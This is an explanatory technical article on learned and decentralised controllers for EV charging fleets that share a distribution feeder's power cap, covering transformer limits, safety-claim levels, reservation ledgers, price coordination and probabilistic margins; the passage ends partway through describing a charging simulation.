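# Learned controllers on a shared feeder: how a common power cap couples a fleet's decisions and what can be assured

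## Feeders, fleets and learned controllers

A distribution grid is the part of the electricity network that carries power from a substation to homes, shops and charging points. Its lines and transformers can each carry a limited amount of power. Electric cars, home batteries and heat pumps draw a lot of it, but they can often run earlier or later, and companies now use software to schedule many of them together. Some of this software uses a scheduling rule produced by machine learning. Instead of an engineer writing the rule by hand, a training program adjusts it over many simulated days until it scores well. When dozens of devices share a line, whether one of them can safely switch on depends on what all the others are doing. That makes it hard to show in advance that a learned rule will keep the line within its limits.

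### From the substation to the charger

Power reaches a distribution substation at high voltage, and a large transformer there steps it down. Several circuits leave the substation, and each one, together with the transformers along it, is a feeder that serves one group of customers. These smaller transformers, on poles or in street cabinets, lower the voltage again to household level, and a short cable runs from there to each meter.

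The feeder cap is the most power that a feeder, or one of its transformers, may carry. Several caps usually apply to a single customer, and the caps at one level of the network can add up to more than the cap at the level above. Lecture slides from Iowa State University describe a typical substation with two transformers of 32 MVA (megavolt-amperes, roughly the same as megawatts for ordinary loads). Each transformer supplies four feeders, each with a peak capacity of 9 MVA. Four fully loaded feeders would need 36 MVA, so the design works only if they do not all reach their peak capacity at the same time.

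Part of the load behind a cap, including most household use such as cooking and lighting, is beyond anyone's control. The headroom is the cap minus this load, which is the power left for the fleet, meaning all the controllable devices behind that cap. Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026), in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, simulated a 42 kW transformer that serves some households and 20 charging ports of about 11 kW each. Together the ports could draw 222 kW, more than five times the cap. On the heaviest day in the test, the household load peaks at 79% of the cap, which leaves about 9 kW, too little for even one port at full power. The cap also drops to between 20 and 38 kW during demand response, when the grid operator temporarily asks for less load. The charging hardware in this simulation enforces the current limit of each port and station, but not the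 transformer's limit.

### Heat and voltage

Flexible load runs into two physical limits. The first is heat. Current warms lines and transformers, and in an oil-filled transformer the weak point is the paper insulation at the hottest spot of the winding. The international loading guide for these transformers, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published as *Power Transformers, Part 7* (2009), sets the normal rate of ageing for ordinary paper at 98 °C and doubles it for every further 6 °C. A quarter of an hour at 116 °C uses up two hours of normal life. If the hot spot spends the rest of the day at 80 °C, where ageing runs at an eighth of the normal rate, the whole day uses up about five hours of life instead of 24. Three hours at 116 °C use up a full day of normal life. The oil also warms slowly, so a short burst of extra power may never bring the winding to 116 °C.

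The guide therefore lets a distribution transformer carry 1.5 times its rated current in ordinary daily cycles, and twice its rated current in an emergency of less than half an hour, if temperatures permit. But a brief, very heavy overload can also destroy a transformer, because above roughly 140 °C gas bubbles can form in moist insulation and weaken it immediately. A long overload can also melt a fuse or open a relay, cutting off supply to every customer behind it.

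Studies of learned controllers seldom model any of this and usually count overload as power above the cap, in kilowatts at one moment or kilowatt-hours over a day. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues say their daily figure is only a proxy for thermal stress, because it leaves out hot-spot temperature, duration, weather and ageing. Four kilowatt-hours of overload on their 42 kW transformer could be 1 kW too much for four hours, which is negligible, or 16 kW too much for fifteen minutes, which is 38% above the cap.

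The second limit is voltage, which falls along a line as customers draw more current and rises when solar panels feed power back. *Voltage Levels on Rural Electric Distribution Systems* (Rural Utilities Service, 2012), a guide for US utilities, recommends 114 to 126 volts at the meter for a nominal 120, or 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal. A feeder that starts at 126 volts may lose 8 volts on the way to the last transformer and 4 more between there and the meter, which gives the lower figure of 114. Many appliances may fail to run or suffer damage outside a somewhat wider band of 110 to 127 volts.

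Most studies of learned control use the same band of 5% either way. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a cost function that adds up how far the voltage at each point of the network strays outside the band. A charger's location matters for voltage in a way that it does not for a transformer's cap, because a charger at the far end of a line pulls the voltage down more than the same charger next to the substation. Both limits are shared constraints, since they apply to the combined effect of many devices and no single device can check them alone.

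### Demand that seldom coincides

Grids are affordable because customers do not all peak together. Planners work with the after-diversity maximum demand, which is the peak of a whole group divided by the number of customers in it. According to *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders* (2024), researchers often study this measure because the group's peak is what matters for the distribution grid. A student project at the University of Strathclyde, *The Impact of Sustainable Communities on the Low Voltage Distribution Network*, explains the idea with kettles, which the homes on a street do not all switch on at the same instant. In an invented but plausible example, a hundred homes might each reach 8 kW at some point in the year while the group never passes 200 kW. A planner could then build for a little over 200 kW instead of 800 kW and save most of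 the cost.

Cars upset this calculation because they charge for hours, unlike a kettle that runs for three minutes, so their charging periods overlap even when nobody coordinates them. Thirty cars at 7 kW would double the peak of those hundred homes. In *Impact of Reactive Power Assumptions on Physics-Informed Assessment of Transformer Ageing*, Lu, Brown and colleagues (2026) modelled home charging that is most likely between seven and eight in the evening and found a household peak more than twice the typical one. They add that much of the equipment now in service in Britain and the EU was installed in the 1950s and 1960s, for a very different kind of load.

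Software can make the overlap worse. Drivers come home at different times, but if a hundred chargers run the same rule and receive the same midnight price, they all start at midnight. Home batteries are even more prone to this, since no cooking or commuting habits spread out their timing. Whoever schedules the fleet has to restore the diversity that the grid's designers assumed, often without knowing exactly how much headroom there is. Papalia, Dawson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* that most distribution operators have few sensors and an incomplete picture of the state of their networks.

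### What a learned controller does

Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The training program tries actions in a system, usually simulated, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts the control rule, called the policy, to increase the expected total reward.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues simulate a charging site whose operator has bought a profile of power for the day and wants the cars to follow it. Every 15 minutes, the policy receives the time, the purchased power, the power drawn in the last interval and the maximum power the connected cars could take. For each transformer, it also receives the cap, any announced reduction and the household load. For each port, it receives whether a car is there and accepting power, how long ago the car arrived and how much energy it has taken. The policy outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each port, which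 is the share of the available current that the port may draw. The reward is the negative of the squared difference between purchased and actual power.

That list does not include departure times or the charge in each battery. Much of a learned controller's appeal is that it works without this information, which public charging operators rarely have. The main alternative, model predictive control, uses a model and forecasts to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It can include explicit limits, but it requires each car's departure time and energy need, and its computation grows with the number of chargers. A trained policy's heavy computation is done beforehand, during training. The one in this study sets 600 ports in at most 2.3 milliseconds on a single thread of a laptop processor.

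*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024), a paper on a software tool for testing such controllers, cites earlier work in which learned controllers roughly matched predictive ones with far less computation, and did better than a simple predictive controller when forecasts were poor. It also notes that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that a system stays within its limits. The training aims to maximize average reward, which a rare disastrous action may barely reduce. Use on real grids is still limited, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026). In their review, Su and colleagues found that real-world training happened mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

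### One controller, many copies or many learners

There are three common ways to divide decisions across a fleet. In the first, one central controller receives all the measurements and sends all the commands. It can add up the fleet's power before it acts, which is necessary under a shared cap. However, it depends on communication with every device, and in a plain design the network grows with each port added. An aggregator, a company or system that controls many customers' devices together, may have thousands of them.

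The second way is to train one policy and apply a copy of it to every device. The controller of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues has 117,634 adjustable numbers whether it serves 20 ports or 600, because every port uses the same ones. Each copy receives the headroom of its own transformer, the share of ports in use there and a summary of what the cars on those ports are doing, so the arrangement still relies on a central view of the site. Without such a summary, copies with similar inputs would make similar choices and recreate the midnight problem.

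The third option is to train a separate agent for each household or device, which suits a street where the devices belong to different people who would rather not share their data. Eichelbeck and colleagues distinguish local constraints, such as the charge limits of one battery, from global ones that depend on everybody's decisions. Researchers generally handle global constraints with a common penalty, so that every agent loses reward if the feeder exceeds its limit. Since all the agents change their behaviour at the same time, each must learn while its environment keeps changing. The usual remedy is to give the agents shared information during training and let each act on its own measurements afterwards. Even then, the grid may not be able to carry the combined result of their decisions. CommonPower's developers think that the plans of customer groups that do not communicate are very unlikely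 to balance across the network, and they always add at least one device that the grid operator can use to make up the difference.

### How strong a safety claim is

Reward alone gives a controller no separate reason to respect a cap, so researchers usually state the limit apart from the goal, in a constrained Markov decision process. This is a problem of repeated decisions under uncertainty in which the policy should earn as much reward as possible while the expected total of some cost stays below a budget:

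$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, r the reward and c the cost at step t, d is the budget, and 𝔼 is the average over all the days on which the policy might run. On a feeder, c can be the kilowatt-hours above the cap in one interval. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues set d to zero. They also require that cars leave with, on average, at least 95% of their expected charge, because a policy that never charged anything would add no overload. Overload cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero would mean practically no overloaded days. A trained policy only comes close to zero, and their paper offers no guarantee for any single interval.

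A claim that a controller is safe can therefore mean different things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort such claims into three levels, and Eichelbeck and colleagues apply the same levels to power grids. At the weakest level, training only encourages the policy to respect the limit, either by penalizing violations or by bounding their expected total. Constrained Markov decision processes belong to this level, as do multipliers, the weights on violations that many methods adjust during training. The main advantage of this level, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is that it needs no explicit model of the grid.

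At the middle level, a chance constraint requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability. The period matters, because a limit that holds with 99% probability in each quarter of an hour would hold through a whole day only 38% of the time if the intervals were independent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a stricter version, which requires the system to stay within its safe range over the entire period with the stated probability. A suitable budget on expected cost can imply this stricter constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

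At the strongest level, the limit holds at every step if certain assumptions are true. The guarantee is typically a proof that a safety filter, a layer that checks or changes each action before it reaches the device, will keep the system within its limits if the grid model and the measurements are right. Eichelbeck and colleagues write that the model can be simple as long as it covers everything the real system can do. Su and colleagues warn that a constraint satisfied in theory can still be violated on real equipment, because simulations differ from actual grids and loads are uncertain.

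Researchers disagree somewhat about which level a grid needs. Eichelbeck and colleagues consider the guaranteed level necessary for real use, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists voltage limits among the cases where even one violation is catastrophic. That seems too strict for small excursions. The Rural Utilities Service accepts that utilities cannot keep every voltage in the normal band at all times, and the transformer guide allows overloads that a guarantee of zero excess would forbid. Su and colleagues take a middle position in which most limits in a power system must hold at every instant, but some line and voltage limits can be exceeded temporarily. For a feeder cap, a guarantee is most justified against overloads large enough to melt a fuse or put gas bubbles into a winding. A limit on an average measured in kilowatt-hours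 gives little protection against those.

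## Why a shared cap cannot be checked one device at a time

Suppose twenty 11 kW car chargers share a feeder whose power cap leaves 100 kW for charging. Eight of them are running and draw 88 kW. The controllers of a ninth and a tenth charger read the feeder's load at the same moment, and each calculates that starting its own charger would bring the total to 99 kW. Both chargers start, and the fleet draws 110 kW.

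Both readings were correct, and either start would have been safe if the other charger had waited. An engineer who tested each controller alone would never find the fault. A rule that stops a charger during an overload would not help much, because both controllers would read 110 kW and stop, and both would then measure 12 kW to spare again.

Random delays make such collisions rarer. If the meter takes a second to catch up and each of the two controllers waits a random time of up to a minute, they start within a second of each other about 3% of the time. If all twelve idle chargers are waiting for the last 11 kW, the chance that another one starts within a second of the first is 18%. Random delays therefore work less well as more devices share the feeder, and they never rule out collisions entirely.

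### The safe set

Let $a_i$ be the power of charger $i$ in kilowatts, $n$ the number of chargers and $C$ the headroom. The safe set contains every joint action, meaning every combination of the chargers' powers, that stays within the headroom:

$$S=\Big\{(a_1,\dots,a_n)\;:\;0\le a_i\le 11,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\le C\Big\}$$

A check that a device can carry out alone comes down to a list of permitted actions for that device, $A_i$. The joint actions that pass all the checks are then the product $A_1\times\dots\times A_n$, which contains every way of picking one action from each list. One of these picks takes the largest action from every list at once, so the checks are sufficient only if

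$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max A_i\le C$$

The individual limits must add up to the headroom or less. The safe set is not a product of individual ranges. Each charger can safely draw 11 kW in some joint action, so a product that included every safe action would also include all twenty chargers drawing 11 kW at once, a total of 220 kW, which is more than the headroom. With two chargers sharing 12 kW, the safe set is a square with one corner cut off, which no rectangle matches exactly.

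Fixed checks on individual chargers forbid most of the joint actions that are safe. If each of the 20 chargers can only be on or off, there are 1,048,576 joint actions, of which 431,910 are safe because at most nine chargers are on. The most permissive fixed checks that still guarantee the cap let nine named chargers run at any time and never let the other eleven run. They permit 512 joint actions, about one in 840 of the safe ones.

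There are 167,960 ways to choose the nine chargers, and every safe joint action fits at least one of them. The fleet could therefore use the whole safe set if someone changed the permissions as cars came and went, but this requires knowledge of the whole fleet. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for learned agents that cooperate under a common safety rule, where the best safe behaviour may need coordinated actions that a split into separate sets would discard. Its method restricts each agent to a set of locally permitted actions and certifies that every combination these sets allow is safe.

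Voltage limits have roughly the same structure, except that each charger's power counts with a weight that depends on its location.

### Dividing the headroom in advance

The simplest remedy is to split the cap equally, limiting each of the twenty chargers to 5 kW. Together they can then never exceed 100 kW, they do not have to communicate, and testing one charger alone is meaningful again. But this leaves capacity unused. When only eight cars are present, they get 40 kW in total, although 88 kW would be safe, and a car that needs 30 kWh waits six hours instead of less than three. Chargers that can only run at full power could not start. Fixed limits must also suit the lowest headroom the operator expects. If household load leaves only 60 kW on winter evenings, each charger is limited to 3 kW, even on summer nights.

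Unequal limits can do better if someone keeps adjusting them, and a simulation from robotics gives an idea of how much. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated small robotic vehicles crossing a 5.2-metre square to random goals. Whenever two vehicles are within 2.4 metres of each other, a safety rule limits their combined motion to prevent a collision. Each vehicle has its own safety filter, so the two must divide responsibility for the rule, and the pair satisfies it if each meets its share. However, a vehicle in a crowd must meet many shares at once, and sometimes no acceleration it can produce satisfies them all.

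Sah and Keshavan call such a control step infeasible. They compared an equal division, a division by each robot's capability, and an optimised division that gives the worst-placed robot as much room as possible. Their reference was a central filter that controls all the robots together. The table gives the percentage of infeasible steps for robots whose maximum acceleration varies up to fourfold.

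| Division of responsibility | 6 robots | 8 robots | 10 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.9 | 46.8 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| By capability | 23.9 | 43.9 | 61.2 | 68.0 |
| Optimised | 6.3 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Central filter (reference) | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 7.0 |

Robots broke the safety distance in 118 of 160 runs with equal shares of responsibility, 121 with shares set by capability and 24 with optimised shares. At one moment with eight robots and 25 nearby pairs, three robots had no admissible action with equal shares, and two had none with shares set by capability. The optimised shares left every robot with at least one, though with almost no margin. To find those shares, a program must solve an optimisation problem over the positions and speeds of the whole fleet, 50 times a second in this simulation. Each robot then checks its own action, but the shares are computed centrally.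 The paper also proves that a safe joint action can exist even when every division of responsibility leaves at least one robot with no admissible action.

These percentages do not apply to a feeder. A moving robot cannot always stop in time, but a charger can draw nothing, so it always has a safe action as long as there is any headroom. Chargers do face a similar problem when drivers have deadlines. A car that needs 40 kWh within five hours must average 8 kW, which is impossible under a 5 kW limit even if half of the other chargers are unused. Some grid operators already use operating envelopes, which are limits they can recalculate so that less of this capacity goes unused.

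### Reserving power before use

A reservation system keeps the full 100 kW available to whichever chargers need it. Each charger must send a request before it starts, and a coordinator records the power it has promised. The coordinator adds each new request to the total already promised and compares the sum with the headroom. If the sum fits, it records the new promise before it replies. In the example, the ninth charger's request brings the total to 99 kW. The tenth charger's request would bring it to 110 kW, so the coordinator refuses it, even though the ninth car has not started drawing power and the meter still reads 88 kW.

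The coordinator has to add each request to the total and record it in one indivisible step. If two servers each held a copy of the ledger and each approved one of the requests, the two requests would together exceed the cap, just as when each device checked the cap alone.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated software agents that buy supplies within individual spending limits. The fleet stayed within its overall risk limit with 10 agents but exceeded it 2.4-fold with 50, 9.7-fold with 200 and 48-fold with 1,000. A shared ledger that reserved each purchase in advance kept the fleet within the limit at every size. This result assumes that the ledger could identify every agent, kept one consistent balance and priced each purchase correctly.

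On a feeder, the main drawback is that the coordinator must communicate with every device, even when the network is unreliable. If a departing car's message gets lost, the ledger keeps 11 kW reserved for an empty parking space. Headroom can also shrink after the coordinator has promised it. If the neighbours turn on their ovens and the headroom falls from 100 to 80 kW, two of the nine running chargers must stop. Permits that expire after a few minutes deal with both problems, because lost reservations lapse and the coordinator can decline to renew permits when headroom shrinks. But short permits require many more messages, and a charger that loses contact must stop when its permit runs out.

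Someone also has to run the ledger, and drivers have to trust that operator to treat them fairly. With long permits, the cars that arrive first charge while later ones wait. But the safety argument for learned controllers becomes much simpler. Whether the fleet stays under the cap now depends on the ledger, the estimate of headroom and whether the chargers stay within their permits, rather than on what a trained policy requests. Engineers can examine all three without understanding the policy.

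### A common price

A price needs less communication, because the operator can broadcast one number. Each charger compares it with the most its owner will pay. Suppose all twenty chargers have the same threshold of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 21 cents the fleet draws nothing, and at 19 cents it draws 220 kW, so no price makes it draw 99 kW. Copies of one learned policy can also switch on or off together, even without a written threshold.

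If the thresholds differed, the load would rise in steps of 11 kW, and a price between the ninth and tenth thresholds would give 99 kW. But someone would have to assign the thresholds and keep them different as cars came and went, which is close to running a reservation list.

Researchers call this synchronised response herding, or a rebound peak. According to *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026), almost every simulation of price-responsive charging produces one, often several times larger than the peak in comparison cases with uncontrolled charging or no electric cars. The paper's own result, however, is that the rebound almost disappears if electric cars are spread evenly across the country, because charging in cheap hours adds demand and so raises the wholesale price in those hours. Electric cars can easily be concentrated on a single feeder. The national price spreads out charging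 overall, but it does not change when one street has three times as many electric cars as the average.

Peaks also depend on how customers form their expectations of one another. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) models customers who pay for their use at the time of the system's peak. Peaks fall consistently when customers respond to the whole history of the others' behaviour, but can increase when customers have little flexibility and respond only to what the others did last. For the same total controllable load, finer control also reduces peaks, so chargers that can only be on or off are at a disadvantage. The paper finds that sending different signals to different customers lessens the herding.

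### Negotiating a plan the day before

The classic methods of price coordination settle the charging plan before anyone plugs in, but even that is difficult. In a small example, twenty cars each need 11 kWh within two hours, and households use 10 kW more in the first hour than in the second. The price in each hour is proportional to the total load, so the second hour starts out cheaper. Every car's software chooses it, which adds 220 kW to that hour in the plan. When the utility announces the new prices, the first hour is much cheaper, so the software switches every car to it. The plans can alternate like this forever.

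Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, in *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, stop the oscillation with an artificial cost for straying from the fleet's average plan. In each round, the utility broadcasts the average, and the software for car $n$ chooses the plan $u_n$ that delivers the energy it needs at the lowest cost:

$$\sum_t \Big[p_t\,u_{n,t}+\delta\,(u_{n,t}-\bar u_t)^2\Big]$$

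Here $p_t$ is the price at time $t$, $\bar u_t$ is the average charging power and $\delta$ sets the strength of the damping. In simulations using demand from a summer day in the American Midwest, the plans settled within a few rounds, but they kept oscillating when $\delta$ was too small.

Ma and colleagues prove that an infinitely large fleet converges to a unique Nash equilibrium under a condition on how steeply the price rises with demand. In this equilibrium, no car can lower its cost by changing only its own plan. The result fills the overnight dip in demand perfectly if all the cars are identical, but the artificial cost distorts it slightly if they differ. The proof assumes that supply and household demand are known in advance and that each car is too small to affect the price. The price depends on regional generating capacity and leaves out network congestion, so the equilibrium does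 not account for a feeder cap. The convergence condition is also hardest to meet when demand approaches generating capacity, because prices usually climb steeply then.

Gan, Topcu and Low, in *Optimal Decentralized Protocol for Electric Vehicle Charging*, compare each new plan with the same car's previous plan instead of the fleet's average. With $N$ cars, each one minimises

$$\sum_t \Big[p_t\,r_{n,t}+\tfrac{N}{2}\,(r_{n,t}-r^{\text{prev}}_{n,t})^2\Big]$$

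where $r_{n,t}$ is its charging power at time $t$ and the price $p_t$ equals the total load in the last round. The added cost disappears as the plans settle, so it does not distort the final result. Gan and colleagues prove that every round reduces the sum of the squared total loads until it reaches the lowest possible value, which is the flattest load the cars' needs allow. This holds even if cars arrive at different times and have different deadlines and charging speeds.

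In the two-hour example, this method finds the answer in one round. The cars draw 105 kW in the first hour and 115 kW in the second, which exactly offsets the difference in household load. But if the headroom is 90 kW in the first hour and 100 kW in the second, the plan exceeds it by 15 kW in both hours, because the cars need 220 kWh and the feeder can supply only 190. Gan and colleagues constrain each car's plan separately, so the permitted plans form a product of individual sets, and the method has no rule for denying a car charge. The utility also fixes the plan a day ahead, so an error in forecasting household demand can also cause an overload.

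Liu, Phanivong and colleagues later added network limits to this kind of planning and derived conditions under which their algorithm converges (*Decentralized Charging Control of Electric Vehicles in Residential Distribution Networks*, 2017).

### Congestion prices in real time

Ardakanian, Rosenberg and Keshav (2013), in *Distributed Control of Electric Vehicle Charging*, dropped the forecasts and borrowed a method from the internet, where computers slow their transmissions when a link is congested. They put the cap into the problem itself:

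$$\max_{x}\ \sum_s \log x_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_s\le m_s,\qquad \sum_{s\ \text{behind}\ l}x_s\le c_l$$

Charger $s$ has rate $x_s$ and maximum rate $m_s$, and line or transformer $l$ has headroom $c_l$. They call the last condition the coupling constraint. The logarithm favours an even distribution because an extra kilowatt raises it more for a car that gets little power than for one that gets a lot.

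Each line and transformer has its own congestion price $\lambda_l$. A device there measures the total load, including the households, and subtracts it from the target level for that line or transformer. The difference equals $c_l-y_l$, where $y_l$ is the power that the chargers draw, and the device uses it to update the price. Each charger then adds up the prices along its path to the substation and sets its rate:

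$$\lambda_l\leftarrow\max\{\lambda_l-\kappa\,(c_l-y_l),\,0\},\qquad x_s=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sum_l\lambda_l},\,m_s\Big\}$$

A positive number $\kappa$ sets the size of each price change. Above a certain price, doubling the price halves the charging rate, so no single threshold makes all the chargers switch together. With eight cars in the opening example, the price falls to zero and each car gets its full 11 kW. With twenty, the price settles at 0.2 and each car gets 5 kW. The method therefore avoids most of the waste of a fixed equal split.

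The load can still exceed the cap while the price adjusts. Suppose eight cars are charging at a price of zero and twelve more plug in at once. All twenty start at 11 kW, for a total of 220 kW. The paper's theorem guarantees convergence if $\kappa$ is less than $2/(m^2LS)$, where $m$ is the highest charging rate, $L$ the largest number of priced lines and transformers on any charger's path, and $S$ the number of chargers. Here that limit is about 0.00083. With $\kappa$ just below it, the load falls from 220 kW to 202 kW after one update, 109 kW after two and 105 kW after three. At the paper's interval of 20 milliseconds between updates, the worst of the overload lasts less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for heating to do any harm.

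Ardakanian and colleagues simulated 18 chargers on a simplified test feeder. With the largest guaranteed step size, the load took 242 updates, or 4.8 seconds, to settle within 5% of its target, and it overshot the transformer's rating by about 4%. In a harsher test, household load jumped from zero to a level that congested the transformer, and the overload lasted 0.6 seconds. That could trip a protective relay, so the design includes an emergency signal that sets all chargers to zero if an overload persists. When the signal was sent after 100 milliseconds of overload, the overload stayed within the 200 milliseconds that they assumed the protection system could tolerate.

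The theorem applies when the number of cars and the household load stay constant, and the authors argue that it remains useful if both change more slowly than the prices. A follow-up paper, *Real-Time Distributed Control for Smart Electric Vehicle Chargers* (Ardakanian, Keshav and Rosenberg, 2014), moved from static to dynamic conditions. The 2013 design also relies on fast, reliable communication, sensors on every line that matters, and synchronised, tamper-proof chargers owned by the utility. Each charger has to follow the rate formula exactly, so the proof would not cover a learned controller that responded differently to the same price, even if it responded sensibly in every test of a single device.

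All of these price methods also need chargers that can run at any rate up to their maximum. For chargers that run at a fixed rate without interruption, Ardakanian and colleagues describe an earlier randomised protocol that finds an approximate solution and almost surely settles into an equilibrium. Stüdli, Middleton and Braslavsky, in *A fixed-structure automaton for load management of electric vehicles*, also control on/off charging, by broadcasting a congestion signal to a simple learning rule. Random choices can break the tie between identical chargers, but they make the total vary over time. If each of the twenty chargers is on with a probability of 45%, the fleet draws 99 kW on average, but sometimes eleven are on at once and draw 121 kW.

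## How often a fleet that meets the cap on average exceeds it

Suppose twenty chargers of 7 kW share a headroom of 56 kW. Each is on 40% of the time, at random and independently of the others, so the fleet draws 56 kW on average. It exceeds the headroom whenever nine or more chargers are on, which happens 40% of the time. A fleet of 100 chargers with a headroom of 280 kW exceeds it 46% of the time, and a fleet of 1,000 with 2,800 kW does so 49% of the time. The figure approaches one half as the fleet grows, because the load is above and below its average about equally often and a larger fleet draws exactly its headroom less often.

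The overloads do become proportionally smaller as the fleet grows. The standard deviation of the load, which measures its typical distance from the average, is 15 kW for twenty chargers, or 27% of their headroom. For 1,000 chargers it is 108 kW, or 4%. An excess of 4% hardly warms a transformer, so frequent overloads may do no harm in a very large fleet of independent chargers, but they are large enough to matter on a street with twenty.

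A limit "on average" can apply to the average load over the day or to the expected load in each interval. Under a daily limit, a fleet with 2,800 kW of headroom may draw 5,600 kW for twelve hours and nothing for the other twelve. A limit on the expected load in each interval rules out that schedule, but the fleet may still draw either 5,600 kW or nothing in each interval, with equal probability. Many training methods instead use a budget on the expected energy above the cap, which is stricter than either limit because unused headroom cannot offset an overload.

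### Where the averaged limit comes from

Researchers enforce the cap only on average because the exact problem is usually too large to solve. Twenty chargers, each with a battery at one of eleven charge levels, have about 670 billion billion joint states. In *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2008), Adelman and Mersereau studied such problems, in which many small decision problems are linked only by limits on their combined actions. Without those limits, a program could solve each small problem separately.

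The method goes back to the mathematician Peter Whittle, who in 1988 considered a manager with $N$ projects who can work on only $M$ of them at a time. The projects are "restless" because they change even when nobody works on them, much as a parked car's departure comes closer whether or not it charges. As Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, Whittle replaced the exact limit on the left with the averaged one on the right:

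$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A_{n,t}=M\ \text{ at every time } t\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}A_n\Big]=M$$

Here $A_n$ is 1 if project $n$ is active and 0 if it rests. A single multiplier can enforce the averaged limit by acting as an equal subsidy to every project for resting. With that subsidy fixed, each project's best plan no longer depends on the others, so the large problem separates into $N$ small ones.

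Whittle then restored the exact limit. For each project, he calculated the subsidy at which working and resting would be equally attractive. His rule activates the $M$ projects with the highest subsidies, so the final schedule never has more than $M$ active projects. The averaged problem provides both this ranking and an upper bound on what any schedule could earn.

*Large-scale Charging of Electric Vehicles* (Yu, Xu and Tong, 2016) uses the averaged limit in the same way, only to obtain a benchmark for the schedule's profit. Drivers tell the scheduler how much charge they need and when they will leave, and the scheduler never runs more chargers at once than the limit allows.

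Two later variants attach a separate multiplier to each time period. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) says this change makes the theory easier for fixed-length problems, and *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) describes a similar construction. The separate multipliers rule out the schedule that doubles its load for half the day. But the relaxed problem's limits still apply to expected values, so they still allow the coin toss.

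Weber and Weiss (1990) proved in *On an index policy for restless bandits* that the best reward per project becomes the same under the exact and averaged limits as $N$ and $M$ grow in proportion. This supports keeping the exact limit in a large fleet, since doing so reduces the reward per project very little. The theorem does not bound how often a policy designed for the averaged limit breaks the exact one.

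*Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that meets several budgets at every step. The policy's loss per device, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of devices. Earlier guarantees for such general problems shrank only as $1/\sqrt N$. The policy counts the devices in each state, calculates how many should take each action for the budgets to hold, and rounds to whole devices. The rounding accounts for the $1/N$ loss. While the fleet is far from its ideal mix of states, the policy handles only some devices this way and steers the rest towards that mix. The proof requires identical devices, a known model and some technical stability conditions. On a feeder, the method would also need a coordinator that can count the whole fleet and tell each charger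 what to do.

### Adding a margin for random variation

Without such a coordinator, each vehicle has to make its own random choice, and the total varies. Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, calculate how far below the cap the average must stay. In their model, $N$ identical vehicles follow one policy, which turns a vehicle's own state and a summary of the fleet into a probability for each action. Standard theory follows only the average fleet, as if $N$ were infinite. Fu and Dubey also follow the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, from one step to the next:

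$$V_{t+1}=B_t V_t B_t^{\mathsf T}+\frac{R_t}{N}$$

The matrix $V_t$ holds the estimated variances and covariances of the shares of vehicles in each state. The first term on the right carries existing deviations forward. If more vehicles than expected are nearly full now, more will probably finish early, and $B_t$ describes how strongly the fleet's response amplifies or dampens that surplus. The second term, which shrinks as the fleet grows, adds new randomness from the vehicles' independent choices and from how quickly each battery fills. A similar formula gives the variance of the share of vehicles that charge fast.

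To turn a variance into a margin, Fu and Dubey use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every probability distribution with a finite variance. If a load has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that it lies at least $k$ above its mean is limited by

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{load}\ge m+k)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+k^2}$$

For this to be at most an allowed probability $\varepsilon$, $\sigma^2(1-\varepsilon)$ can be at most $\varepsilon k^2$. The margin must therefore satisfy

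$$k\ \ge\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

The square root is 1.53 for an allowed probability of 30%, 3 for 10% and almost 10 for 1%. A program searches for the policy with the highest reward whose mean plus margin stays within the cap. It improves the policy in small steps using simplified versions of the formulas, and checks each step against the full formulas before accepting it.

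The variance formula and the trajectory of the average fleet are both approximations, because a nonlinear policy's average response differs from its response to the average fleet. Fu and Dubey prove that the cap holds with the required probability if the margin also covers proven bounds on the errors in both approximations. The margins they report for the charging test come from the approximate formulas.

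### The charging test

The test is a simulation in which every car starts empty and has twelve time steps to charge. Fast charging adds 10 or 20% of the battery's capacity in a step and earns a reward of 3. Slow charging usually adds 10% and earns 1. The cap is half the cars charging fast at once, and the chance of exceeding it must be no more than 30% in each step. Slow charging does not count towards the cap, although it would on a real transformer. There must also be at least a 90% chance that at least 80% of the cars are at least 80% full by the end.

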